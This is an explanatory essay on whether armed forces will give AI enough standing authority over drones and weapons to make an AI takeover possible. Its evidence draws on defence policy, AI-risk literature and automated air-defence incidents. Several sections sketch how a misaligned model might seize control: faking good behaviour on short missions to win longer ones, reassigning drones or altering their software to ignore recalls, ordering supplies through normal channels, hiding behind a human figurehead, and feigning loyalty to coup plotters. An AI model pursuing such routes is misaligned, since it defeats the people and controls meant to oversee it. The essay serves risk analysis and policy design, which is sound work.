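# Will militaries give AI enough standing authority to make a takeover possible?

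## The question and the terms it needs

Armed forces use AI models to find and rank targets, and several are building software that can direct many drones at once. How much authority commanders give such software, and for how long, matters to a debate in AI safety. Some researchers fear that a model could carry out a takeover using weapons a state had already put under its control. Others reply that no armed force delegates on that scale.

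Two imagined cases show the difference between them. In the first, a model in a targeting office sifts a night's satellite images and intercepted radio traffic and lists forty sites in order of importance. An officer approves some strikes and rejects others, and the model then has nothing left to do. In the second, a navy puts a model in charge of several hundred armed drones, with an order to keep a strait closed to enemy shipping until told otherwise. The model decides where the drones patrol, which vessels they attack and when they come back to recharge, and it operates for weeks without a new order.

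If the model in the targeting office had aims of its own, it could do little to pursue them. It could move a site up the list or leave one off, and a tired officer might miss that, but it could not fire anything. The model in the strait would already control the weapons. It would also have time to prepare, and much of its preparation (massing drones in one place, holding some in reserve, learning how quickly headquarters notices a change) would look like ordinary work. The navy could still revoke the order, but that would help only if the drones then obeyed. People who worry about misaligned AI therefore pay more attention to the strait than to the office. The office arrangement still carries some risk, because an officer who approves everything on the list has in effect let the model choose the targets.

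Drone forces large enough to make the strait case imaginable are taking shape. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US plan to put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, which is to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The memo's deadlines cover the choice of a commander, career fields for robotics and talks with Congress about legal powers, and none of them involves giving authority to software.

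### Takeover and misalignment

A takeover happens when AI systems take control of a state or its armed forces from humans, and people cannot win it back. Some writers use the word only for a loss of control over the whole world. AI control of one large state's forces would itself be catastrophic, and it is the part of the problem that military delegation affects most directly.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It may pursue them competently and may have reason to hide them. This differs from a malfunction, in which a system fails at its intended task, as when a drone hits a bus it misidentified as an army truck.

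Military safety policy developed to deal with breakdowns. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking among the causes of weapon failure. The list is open-ended, so it could include a misaligned model. But the directive is chiefly meant to prevent the "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. A model that slowly gathers power without using force does not cause one.

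### The kill chain and the people in it

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from noticing a target to checking whether a strike destroyed it. The six steps in US doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that US airmen have used this model since the late 1990s. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing exactly where it is, and tracking means following its movements. In the "target" step, the force chooses a weapon and the aircraft, ship or launcher to deliver it, according to Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries*. Engaging means firing the weapon, and assessing means judging the result.

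*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 commanders diverted a B-1 bomber, and by 3 its bombs had left a crater. The chain took about an hour. US troops captured Saddam alive that December, so either the report was false or out of date, or the bombs missed him. A model could speed up any of the chain's six steps. Engagement authority, the power to decide that a weapon is fired at a particular target, is separate. A force can automate nearly everything around that decision and still leave it to an officer.

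Command and control is a commander's authority over assigned forces, together with the staff, communications and software used to exercise it. Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, against whom and with how much force troops may fight. They may, for example, allow a sentry to return fire without first radioing for permission. People therefore already have standing permission to use force, and the dispute is over extending it to software.

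Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human role by its position relative to a decision "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces one influential definition to Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 described human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and use force only on a human command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the loop terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, roughly as follows.

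| Position of the human | What the person does | Category in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Chooses or approves each target before the weapon engages it | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an engagement | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Out of the loop | Nothing after activation | Autonomous |

The directive counts the supervised weapons in the middle row as autonomous because they can pick and attack a target before the supervisor does anything. This causes confusion because in everyday speech "autonomous" suggests that a weapon has no supervisor.

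### How long authority lasts, and who really holds it

The loop terms describe a single decision to shoot and leave out duration. A sailor who can veto shots is "on the loop" whether overseeing one gun for ten minutes or five hundred drones for a month.

Episodic authority is permission limited to one mission, target set, area or period, after which it lapses. The Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the early 1990s, hunts for enemy radars and dives on them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition. No human has to choose the radar, but the Harpy's authority is episodic because it ends when the drone is destroyed. Standing authority lasts until someone withdraws it and doesn't require a new order for each action. A base commander who switches on an automatic gun against incoming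 rockets and leaves it on has granted standing authority, but of a very narrow kind, because the gun can only shoot at rockets that come near it.

Limits on a mission can also widen. Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that a weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will stop or ask for more input if it can't. For semi-autonomous weapons, it lets an operator choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. An article in Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the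 formation. Allowing this would turn permission to attack one group into permission to search for targets.

Takeover-relevant authority is delegated power that is broad enough, lasts long enough and is hard enough to revoke that a model holding it could resist or displace human control of a state or its forces. The gun at the base has too narrow a task to qualify, and the Harpy doesn't operate for long enough. The model in the strait has plenty of breadth and duration, but how much its authority matters depends heavily on whether the navy could really switch it off.

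A system's formal authority is what the rules let it decide, while its actual authority is what it decides in practice because people accept its output. An officer who has ten seconds for each strike and has not rejected a recommendation in a month holds formal authority but may have very little actual authority. Critics raised this worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). CNN reported in May 2026 that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI.

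Practice can also be stricter than the rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on US defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the policy contained no such requirement. What weapons can do is also a poor guide to what commanders let them do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself under supervision, but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

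### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The definition depends on the human's role in targeting, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so a fairly simple weapon like the Harpy can qualify, while a very capable one does not if a person picks its targets.

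Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued in July 2026, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, that people apply this test to the wrong object. Officials ask whether the "effector", the drone or munition that delivers the explosive, chooses its own target. The drones are coordinated by orchestration software, which merges sensor feeds, tracks whose drone is where, and assigns tasks across hundreds or thousands of them. Ukraine's Delta system, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, has grown into software of this type. Bondar and Mande expect that such software will soon select targets and order strikes without a human operator, and the software would then make the lethal decision. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands munitions.

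The directive's present wording partly supports them. It defines an operator as a person, so when a program chooses a drone's target, no operator has selected it. On a strict reading, the drone and the program together are therefore already an autonomous weapon system. But the directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a developer could describe a tasking program as planning software that only sends messages to weapons. Reviewers would then examine each drone, find that it only flies where it is directed, and never examine the program. Just Security reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms, which would make any policy built around single weapons harder to apply.

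Bondar and Mande want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, and takeover is not their subject. They are inconsistent about how far rivals have got, writing in one place that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Their point about the definition does not depend on either claim. It matters for takeover because the model in the strait is orchestration software. If reviewers look only at munitions, a force could hand over a great deal of authority without any single weapon meeting the definition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon an occasion to close this gap by ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

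### The dispute and the evidence

Sceptics of the takeover scenario argue that militaries use models for narrow tasks, one operation at a time, under a human commander who is responsible for the result. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to CNN. Four pressures push toward more delegation. The first is the speed of attack. A war between major powers is likely to involve fleeting targets in unprecedented numbers and at unprecedented speed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The second is jamming, which cuts the radio link that most drones depend on, so a drone that cannot act alone drifts off or falls. The third is a shortage of operators. Bondar and Mande of CSIS count three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine. The fourth is fear of rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired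 US lieutenant general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI in ways the United States does not. US officials have said that competitors' choices may compel the United States to build lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this dispute. Conceptual argument can identify which sorts of authority a misaligned model could exploit, but it can't establish whether a government will grant them. Evidence on that includes decades of records of what officers delegated to automated air defences and nuclear systems, though those machines followed fixed rules and had no aims to conceal. Earlier forecasts of robot armies give some idea of how often such predictions come true on time. The wars in Ukraine and Iran show what commanders do under fire with the technology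 of 2026, but the reports are patchy and often come from people with something to sell or hide. In experiments, researchers can vary one condition and measure how readily people approve a machine's advice, or how a model behaves in simulated command, though careless decisions there don't kill anyone. Laws and doctrine record governments' commitments, but governments can rewrite them, sometimes within 90 days.

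Whether a takeover becomes possible depends on decisions officials have not yet made about models developers have not yet built, perhaps during a war that has not started. A navy that limits AI's authority in peacetime may drop those limits if it loses radio contact with its forces. Soldiers at the front may be quick to hand control to AI, but that may be weak evidence of how a general staff would treat a system that commands a whole fleet. Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the forecast, so a forecaster who relies on only one has to assume the rest.

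## Which kinds of military authority would matter for an AI takeover

### The sceptical argument

The case against a military route to takeover starts from what armed forces do with models now. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Models get narrow roles, such as ranking targets or steering a drone through the last stretch of its flight.
2. Their authority lapses when the mission ends.
3. People supervise them and can stop them.
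4. So lasting control of weapons is not on offer, and a misaligned model would have no army to turn against anyone.

The conclusion also depends on armed forces continuing to behave this way and on a model having no other way to get weapons. Sceptics rarely state either assumption.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) finds it alarming that AI agents have escaped from test environments and hacked companies, but thinks this is unlikely to lead to rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. Steckler expects national security officials to dismiss anyone who says it will. As an example of the opposite view, Steckler cites the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes agents gradually taking over an AI company and the development of its future systems. By then, Cotra writes, "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems".

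Most military roles for models are narrow today, but a narrow task can have wide effects. A single target recommender, for example, may serve every air base in a theatre of war. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a system which only advises can shape decisions to kill. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting much like one general agent. Keeping roles narrow is also a choice, and some people in military circles oppose it. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, a US Army War College essay that isn't official policy, argue for developing "empowered military AI" that makes lethal decisions independently. They argue that moral objections have rarely stopped new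 weapons, and that rules work better once a weapon has spread.

How much protection a time limit gives depends on what enforces it. The Harpy's permission ends because the drone blows up. If a permission ends only because an order expires, staff can renew the order every morning for a year, by which point it is in effect standing authority. A time limit also doesn't change the model, so if today's model has an unwanted aim, the copy that flies tomorrow's mission has it too. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after deployment, because an open attempt to gain power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. Such a system could behave well on a series of short missions in order to be given a longer one.

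Supervision is harder to assess because it can fail in several ways. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires, among other things, somebody who can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A headquarters that sees a battle only through a model's own reports may not notice a problem. If it does, it may lack the time to decide or the radio link to intervene. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) can switch between waiting for human approval and acting alone, depending on the mission. They also report that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when nobody is sure who may overrule the machine. A misaligned model might also try to get around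 its supervisors.

The sceptical argument is close to right about 2026, but as a forecast it needs a reason for armed forces to stop roughly where they are. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason why they might not. It describes two imaginary investment firms with equally good trading models. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its model blindly. If the models beat human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

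Navies face less pressure than trading firms to trust AI in peacetime. A trading firm finds out every day whether caution cost it money, but a navy may go decades without a major battle and can stay cautious with little visible disadvantage. Trusting a model blindly also puts an organization at a disadvantage if the model is worse than the staff it replaces. But a navy that avoided the pressure in peacetime would face it all at once when a war began, with little time for testing.

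### Five dimensions of delegated authority

Most delegation to software has nothing to do with takeover. Five features help to pick out the kind that does.

Scope of effects is the most a model could do with the systems it can already access. If the model is misaligned, what it can physically do matters more than what it is permitted to do. For example, if a model controls a gun that can point at friendly ships, ordering it not to fire on them does little to reduce its scope of effects.

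Duration is how long a model can operate before a person must act to keep it going. The number of forces includes the units a model commands and the units that run copies of it, since both could act on the same unwanted aim.

How easily an AI's authority can be revoked depends on how fast people could notice a problem, agree to act and put the weapons under someone else's control, and on what they would lose by switching the AI off. MIRI's essay describes a hypothetical hospital that saves one hundred lives a week before adopting AI and two hundred afterward. Nobody there would see removing the AI as a return to normal, because a hundred more patients would die each week. A base that relies on a model to stop incoming missiles would be in the same position, and its commander might keep the model running through an attack despite suspecting a problem with it.

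The last feature is a model's power to extend its own authority, for example by giving units new tasks, changing their software or drawing on more weapons. It deserves more attention than the other features because it can alter all of them. A model allowed to reassign drones can increase the number under its command, and one allowed to update their software could make them ignore a recall.

The table applies these features to five cases. The entries are judgements about a typical version of each, and a particular system could differ.

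| Case | Scope of effects | Duration | Forces under one model | Revocation | Power to extend itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Small: objects near one ship | Hours or days, while switched on | One gun, though other ships may carry the same software | Easy: a sailor turns it off | None |
| Terminally guided drone | Small: usually one target | Seconds or minutes | One drone, though thousands may run the same software | Often impossible once the link is lost, but the flight soon ends | None |
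| Target recommender | Potentially large, but only through strikes that people approve | Each list expires; the system may serve for a whole campaign | Commands none; may influence many | Easy on paper; harder once staff have no other source of targets | Little, beyond steering what people look at |
| Orchestration software with a standing mission | Large: everything its armed units can reach | Weeks or longer | Hundreds or thousands of units | Depends on whether the units will take orders by another route | High if it can retask units or change their software |
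| Automated nuclear retaliation | Enormous: whole countries | Possibly years on standby, then one use | Part or all of a nuclear arsenal | Possible before launch, impossible after | None if it follows a fixed rule |

Ship defences, which armed forces have used for decades, score low on almost every measure. The terminally guided drone does too, although it may be the hardest of the five systems to call back. A target recommender scores higher as its users stop checking its recommendations.

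Orchestration software scores high in every column only under certain settings. If the same program is limited to a twelve-hour mission and a fixed list of drones, and a separate radio channel can ground them all, its scores fall most of the way to those of the single drone. Whether a particular program could support a takeover therefore depends on how long it runs, what it may change and who else can command the drones.

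### Why lethal force is not enough

Automated nuclear retaliation, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, could kill more people than anything else in the table. It would still be a poor tool for taking over a state, because it can destroy cities but can't occupy them, collect taxes or stop the surviving army from regrouping. A misaligned model in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, which might deter people from shutting it down but wouldn't give it day-to-day command of a country.

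A takeover has to outlast any remaining human forces, but military machines depend on people. Suppose the navy's model in the strait used 300 drones against the navy and lost five a day to breakdowns, accidents and enemy fire. Without new deliveries, the fleet would be gone in two months. The drones would probably stop operating much sooner, because they recharge at stations where human crews could cut the power. Aircraft that need fuel, launchers that need missiles and engines that need mechanics depend on people in the same way.

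Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked with a team to study how AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need: the objective itself, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. Even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Extinction is a harder goal than takeover. A takeover can leave people alive and working, so an AI could still depend on human support if it could get enough people to cooperate. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats among the ways an AI might try to get that cooperation.

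Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that people would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so an AI could take as long as it liked over the rest of its plan. This is a fair point about what happens after a takeover. It does less to explain how a takeover would succeed, because a long struggle favours people while they still hold the fuel depots and arms factories.

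However, a takeover may not require beating the whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces from intervening. But soldiers who stand aside in a coup usually expect a human government to keep paying them, so a takeover openly led by an AI might meet more resistance. A model that worked behind a human figurehead could avoid that problem for a while.

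Authority over people also matters. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a ban on "AI generals", systems that direct the actions of human soldiers. They worry mainly about error and misplaced trust. But a model authorized to give soldiers orders can also use that authority to supply a takeover. It can send for fuel, ammunition and mechanics through normal channels, and the people who deliver them will think they are doing their jobs. The authority to give routine orders to a supply depot could help a takeover more than another hundred armed drones would.

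### One model across many systems

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains why human armies are hard to subvert all at once. Orders pass through many officers and soldiers, each of whom is expected to use independent judgment in very narrow circumstances, so no single mistake, hack or illegal order is enough to cause a catastrophe. As machines replace these people, control can become concentrated at a single point at the top. In the extreme case, one misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force.

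The risk of takeover depends heavily on whether the machines share a model. Suppose a country has ten fleets, and any given model has a 1 in 100 chance of being misaligned. If all ten fleets run the same model, the chance that all ten are misaligned is also 1 in 100. If each runs a separately developed model, and the faults are independent, that chance falls to one in a hundred billion billion, but the chance that at least one fleet is misaligned rises to nearly 1 in 10. Separate models therefore make a local disaster more likely but a total one far less likely. This lowers the risk of takeover, because if one fleet is misaligned, the other nine can fight it.

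Real faults would not be independent, because developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same data. Forethought's report adds that if one company's AI did most of the design work for a country's weapons, the weapons might reuse the same software and share the same weaknesses, even if different companies held the contracts. The true risk therefore lies at some unknown point between the two figures.

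A buyer also cannot determine by inspection whether a model will cause harm later. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI models, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive.

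Where the shared model runs also matters. Jamming can cut off a single copy that commands a thousand drones by radio, but drones that each carry their own copy can keep acting without a link. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do. Copies that can't communicate would find this harder, but they might still act together if they shared an aim and could all observe the same signal, such as the outbreak of a war.

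Torges recommends borrowing from nuclear command. Containment, as Torges calls it, limits how much of the force any one part of the network can reach and avoids weaknesses that every part shares. Torges expects commanders to accept this because it protects their control. However, armed forces buy orchestration software so that one system can see and direct everything. Each barrier between units reduces that benefit, and armed forces would be most tempted to remove the barriers in a war that was going badly.

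### Takeover without granted authority

Some people who worry about AI think that military delegation is not the main issue, because a capable enough AI would not need anyone to give it weapons. Holden Karnofsky argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes a model that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do at a computer, and no more. Training such a model would take so much computing power that its developer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve US military personnel. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with ours, they could earn money, recruit human helpers and set up an "AI headquarters" at a site that people would find hard to shut down. From there they could build weapons or break into weapons systems that belong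 to others.

Carlsmith covers similar ground but puts more weight on the obstacles. An AI would have to hack past the defences in use at the time, factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and other AI systems may help people resist. Carlsmith calls going from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial".

MIRI's essay argues that AI won't need to seize important systems because people will hand them over "willingly and enthusiastically". This differs from the objection above, which the essay is often cited to support and which its title suggests. The claim is about power grids, finance and the internet. If it is right, generals could refuse to put AI in charge of any weapon and still depend on it for their bases' electricity. The essay also doubts that people would manage to switch such systems off. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's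 power for two minutes as a tribute, but after an outcry over the cost and danger, it settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. An armed force has an advantage in switching systems off because it has one chain of command and does not have to persuade a whole country before it grounds its drones.

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both treat military delegation as relevant to a takeover. Karnofsky writes that if AIs were already operating many drones and other military equipment, defending some territory "could be pretty straightforward". Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system could control automated weapons and infrastructure much more easily than anything that needs human labour. Delegation therefore affects how easy a takeover would be and how soon it could happen more than whether it is possible.

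The size of that change depends on the model's abilities. A weak model could not run a rebellion even if it had a fleet, while an extremely capable one might manage without any. Models in between, perhaps across a wide range of ability, could win with weapons they already held but could not acquire those weapons from nothing, so the decisions of armed forces could settle the outcome. Delegation would also remove some of the warning signs. An AI that has to build a secret headquarters must buy land, hire people and move money, any of which may attract attention, but a model already in command of drones would not need to do these things.

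### People using loyal military AI

The other objection is that people pose the nearer danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a president, general or company executive could use AI to seize power, whether or not developers learn to align it. If developers do learn, a leader could align the AI to one person.

Anyone who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade troops to take part, and in established democracies troops rarely agree. The report argues that replacing troops with machines would remove that check. In one scenario, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first, so the robots might follow an illegal order. An executive at an AI company might also have each generation of models build a secret loyalty into the next, until the models that run weapons have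 it too. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could break into military systems, and someone with a highly automated industry could build a private force. All of these scenarios require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025.

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes why autocrats would be tempted to use AI to watch officials more closely or replace them. Capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, so dictators tend to hire loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI seems to offer a way to avoid this problem. Gunitsky doubts that it will work so neatly, and recalls a Stanisław Lem fable in which a paranoid king has himself mechanically extended through his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams begin to plot against him when he falls asleep.

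nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts a number on the wider risk: about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. The estimate rests largely on gut feeling. It also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, so it can't be compared directly with estimates of takeover by misaligned AI.

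Forethought's report recommends that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group, so that a general would need their cooperation, or using a large group could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The report also recommends that governments buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI projects, and that the weapons have a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. More tentatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

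Several of these limits would work just as well against a misaligned model, because separate suppliers, small commands and an independent off-switch all reduce what one bad system can do. To prevent coups, the report recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders even when a commander insists they are lawful. But letting weapons judge when to disobey could be dangerous if the model is misaligned, since it could use the law as an excuse. Torges suggests keeping the grounds for refusal narrow, but observes that leaders tend to resist any check on their own orders, and usually have to agree before anyone can install one.

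A coup could also lead to an AI takeover that the plotters did not intend. Forethought's report warns that plotters might unknowingly use AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that the AI might then seize power from them. By then the plotters would have replaced many of the soldiers who could have stopped it.

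## Automated air and missile defence

More than forty years ago, navies and armies began letting machines fire without a human order for each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can choose and attack targets this way under set conditions. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) reports that at least 89 militaries operate air defences, though the amount of automation varies. Crews have used these weapons in war and have sometimes killed the wrong people with them, so this record is better evidence than a thought experiment of how officers handle machines with standing authority to fire.

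### From detection to firing

Phalanx is a 20 mm ship's gun with its own radar, built to stop missiles that have got past every other defence. The U.S. Navy tested it at sea in 1977 and ordered it into production the next year. When the radar detects an object, the gun's computer measures its speed and course and works out whether it threatens the ship. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing, and a sailor fires. In automatic mode, the gun tracks the target, shoots, checks whether the target has been destroyed and looks for the next one. The sailor can only break off the engagement, so the crew's main decision is when to switch to automatic.

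The US military also uses Phalanx on land to defend against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, a role known as C-RAM (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job with missiles, but its software also predicts where each rocket will land, so that the battery can ignore those heading for open ground. People decide beforehand which areas to protect. Israel has published little about how often crews let Iron Dome fire without approving the launch.

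Aegis defends a group of ships and can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, describes how it engages a target. Radar detects an object, and computers merge data from several sensors into one track. Operators select a weapon while the software calculates where and when to intercept, and then the ship fires.

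The ship's "doctrine statements", which are rules the crew enters in advance, can greatly reduce the operators' role. A rule might cover any unidentified object that approaches from the north, below a certain height, above a certain speed and within a certain range. The crew also chooses the response, from an alert on a screen to a launch. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever fits the rule unless somebody stops it. An officer has still made a judgement, but perhaps hours earlier, and about a type of object instead of a particular one.

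Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks automation suited Safeguard, which would have been used only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched it on. The Army was pleased with the results and came to rely on automatic mode.

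### The machine-speed argument

The argument for automatic modes is that some attacks leave too little time for a person to decide. How little depends mostly on the curve of the Earth, which hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The greatest distance at which a radar can see a target, in kilometres, is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. The 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 1,000 m/s it takes 28 seconds.

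The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and the ship's interceptors average 800 m/s. An interceptor needs about 6 seconds to fly 5 km, so the crew must launch it about 6 seconds before the missile reaches that distance.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first radar contact to impact | 92 seconds | 28 seconds |
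| Time to identify it and decide | 69 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time for each, if eight arrive together | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |

One person could reasonably assess a single slow missile, but not eight fast ones. Short warning times also help to explain why automatic authority tends to last. A crew with 28 seconds' warning doesn't have time to decide during an attack whether to trust the machine, so it has to switch on the automatic mode beforehand. It then has to leave it on for as long as an attack might come, which could be weeks in a dangerous strait.

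However, time is short partly because of where the radar is. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 m could in principle detect the same missile 400 km away. For a missile at the slower speed, that would give the ship 22 minutes' warning, provided that the aircraft's data link worked. The argument also applies only to decisions that must be made in seconds. Officers usually have hours to decide where the ship sails or which enemy vessels to hunt, so a shortage of time is not a reason to give those decisions to a machine.

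### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis-equipped US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 had left Bandar Abbas about seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

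The captain, not Aegis, made the decision to fire. The ship's recordings showed that its sensors had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, and Navy investigators blamed mistakes by people under stress. The crew killed 290 civilians despite having several minutes and accurate data. The disaster is therefore poor evidence that automated weapons are dangerous, but it shows how little protection human approval may give.

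### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. In March 2003, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as one of these radar-homing missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The crew did not stop the engagement, and the two men in the Tornado died.

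Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any further shot. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the software already had permission to fire, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

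The second shootdown bears more directly on takeover than the first. People had noticed a problem and tried to take back the machine's authority, but they had blocked the launchers without withdrawing its permission to fire. The officer who lifted the block had either forgotten or never known that the permission was still in place. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

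A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. US Patriot units shot down two of these aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those shootdowns made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements. If nearly everything in the sky is friendly, friendly aircraft can be a large share of what a system fires at even if it almost never mistakes one for an enemy.

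The task force also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other units and could be "very much alone". Their operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

### Operators who watch but cannot judge

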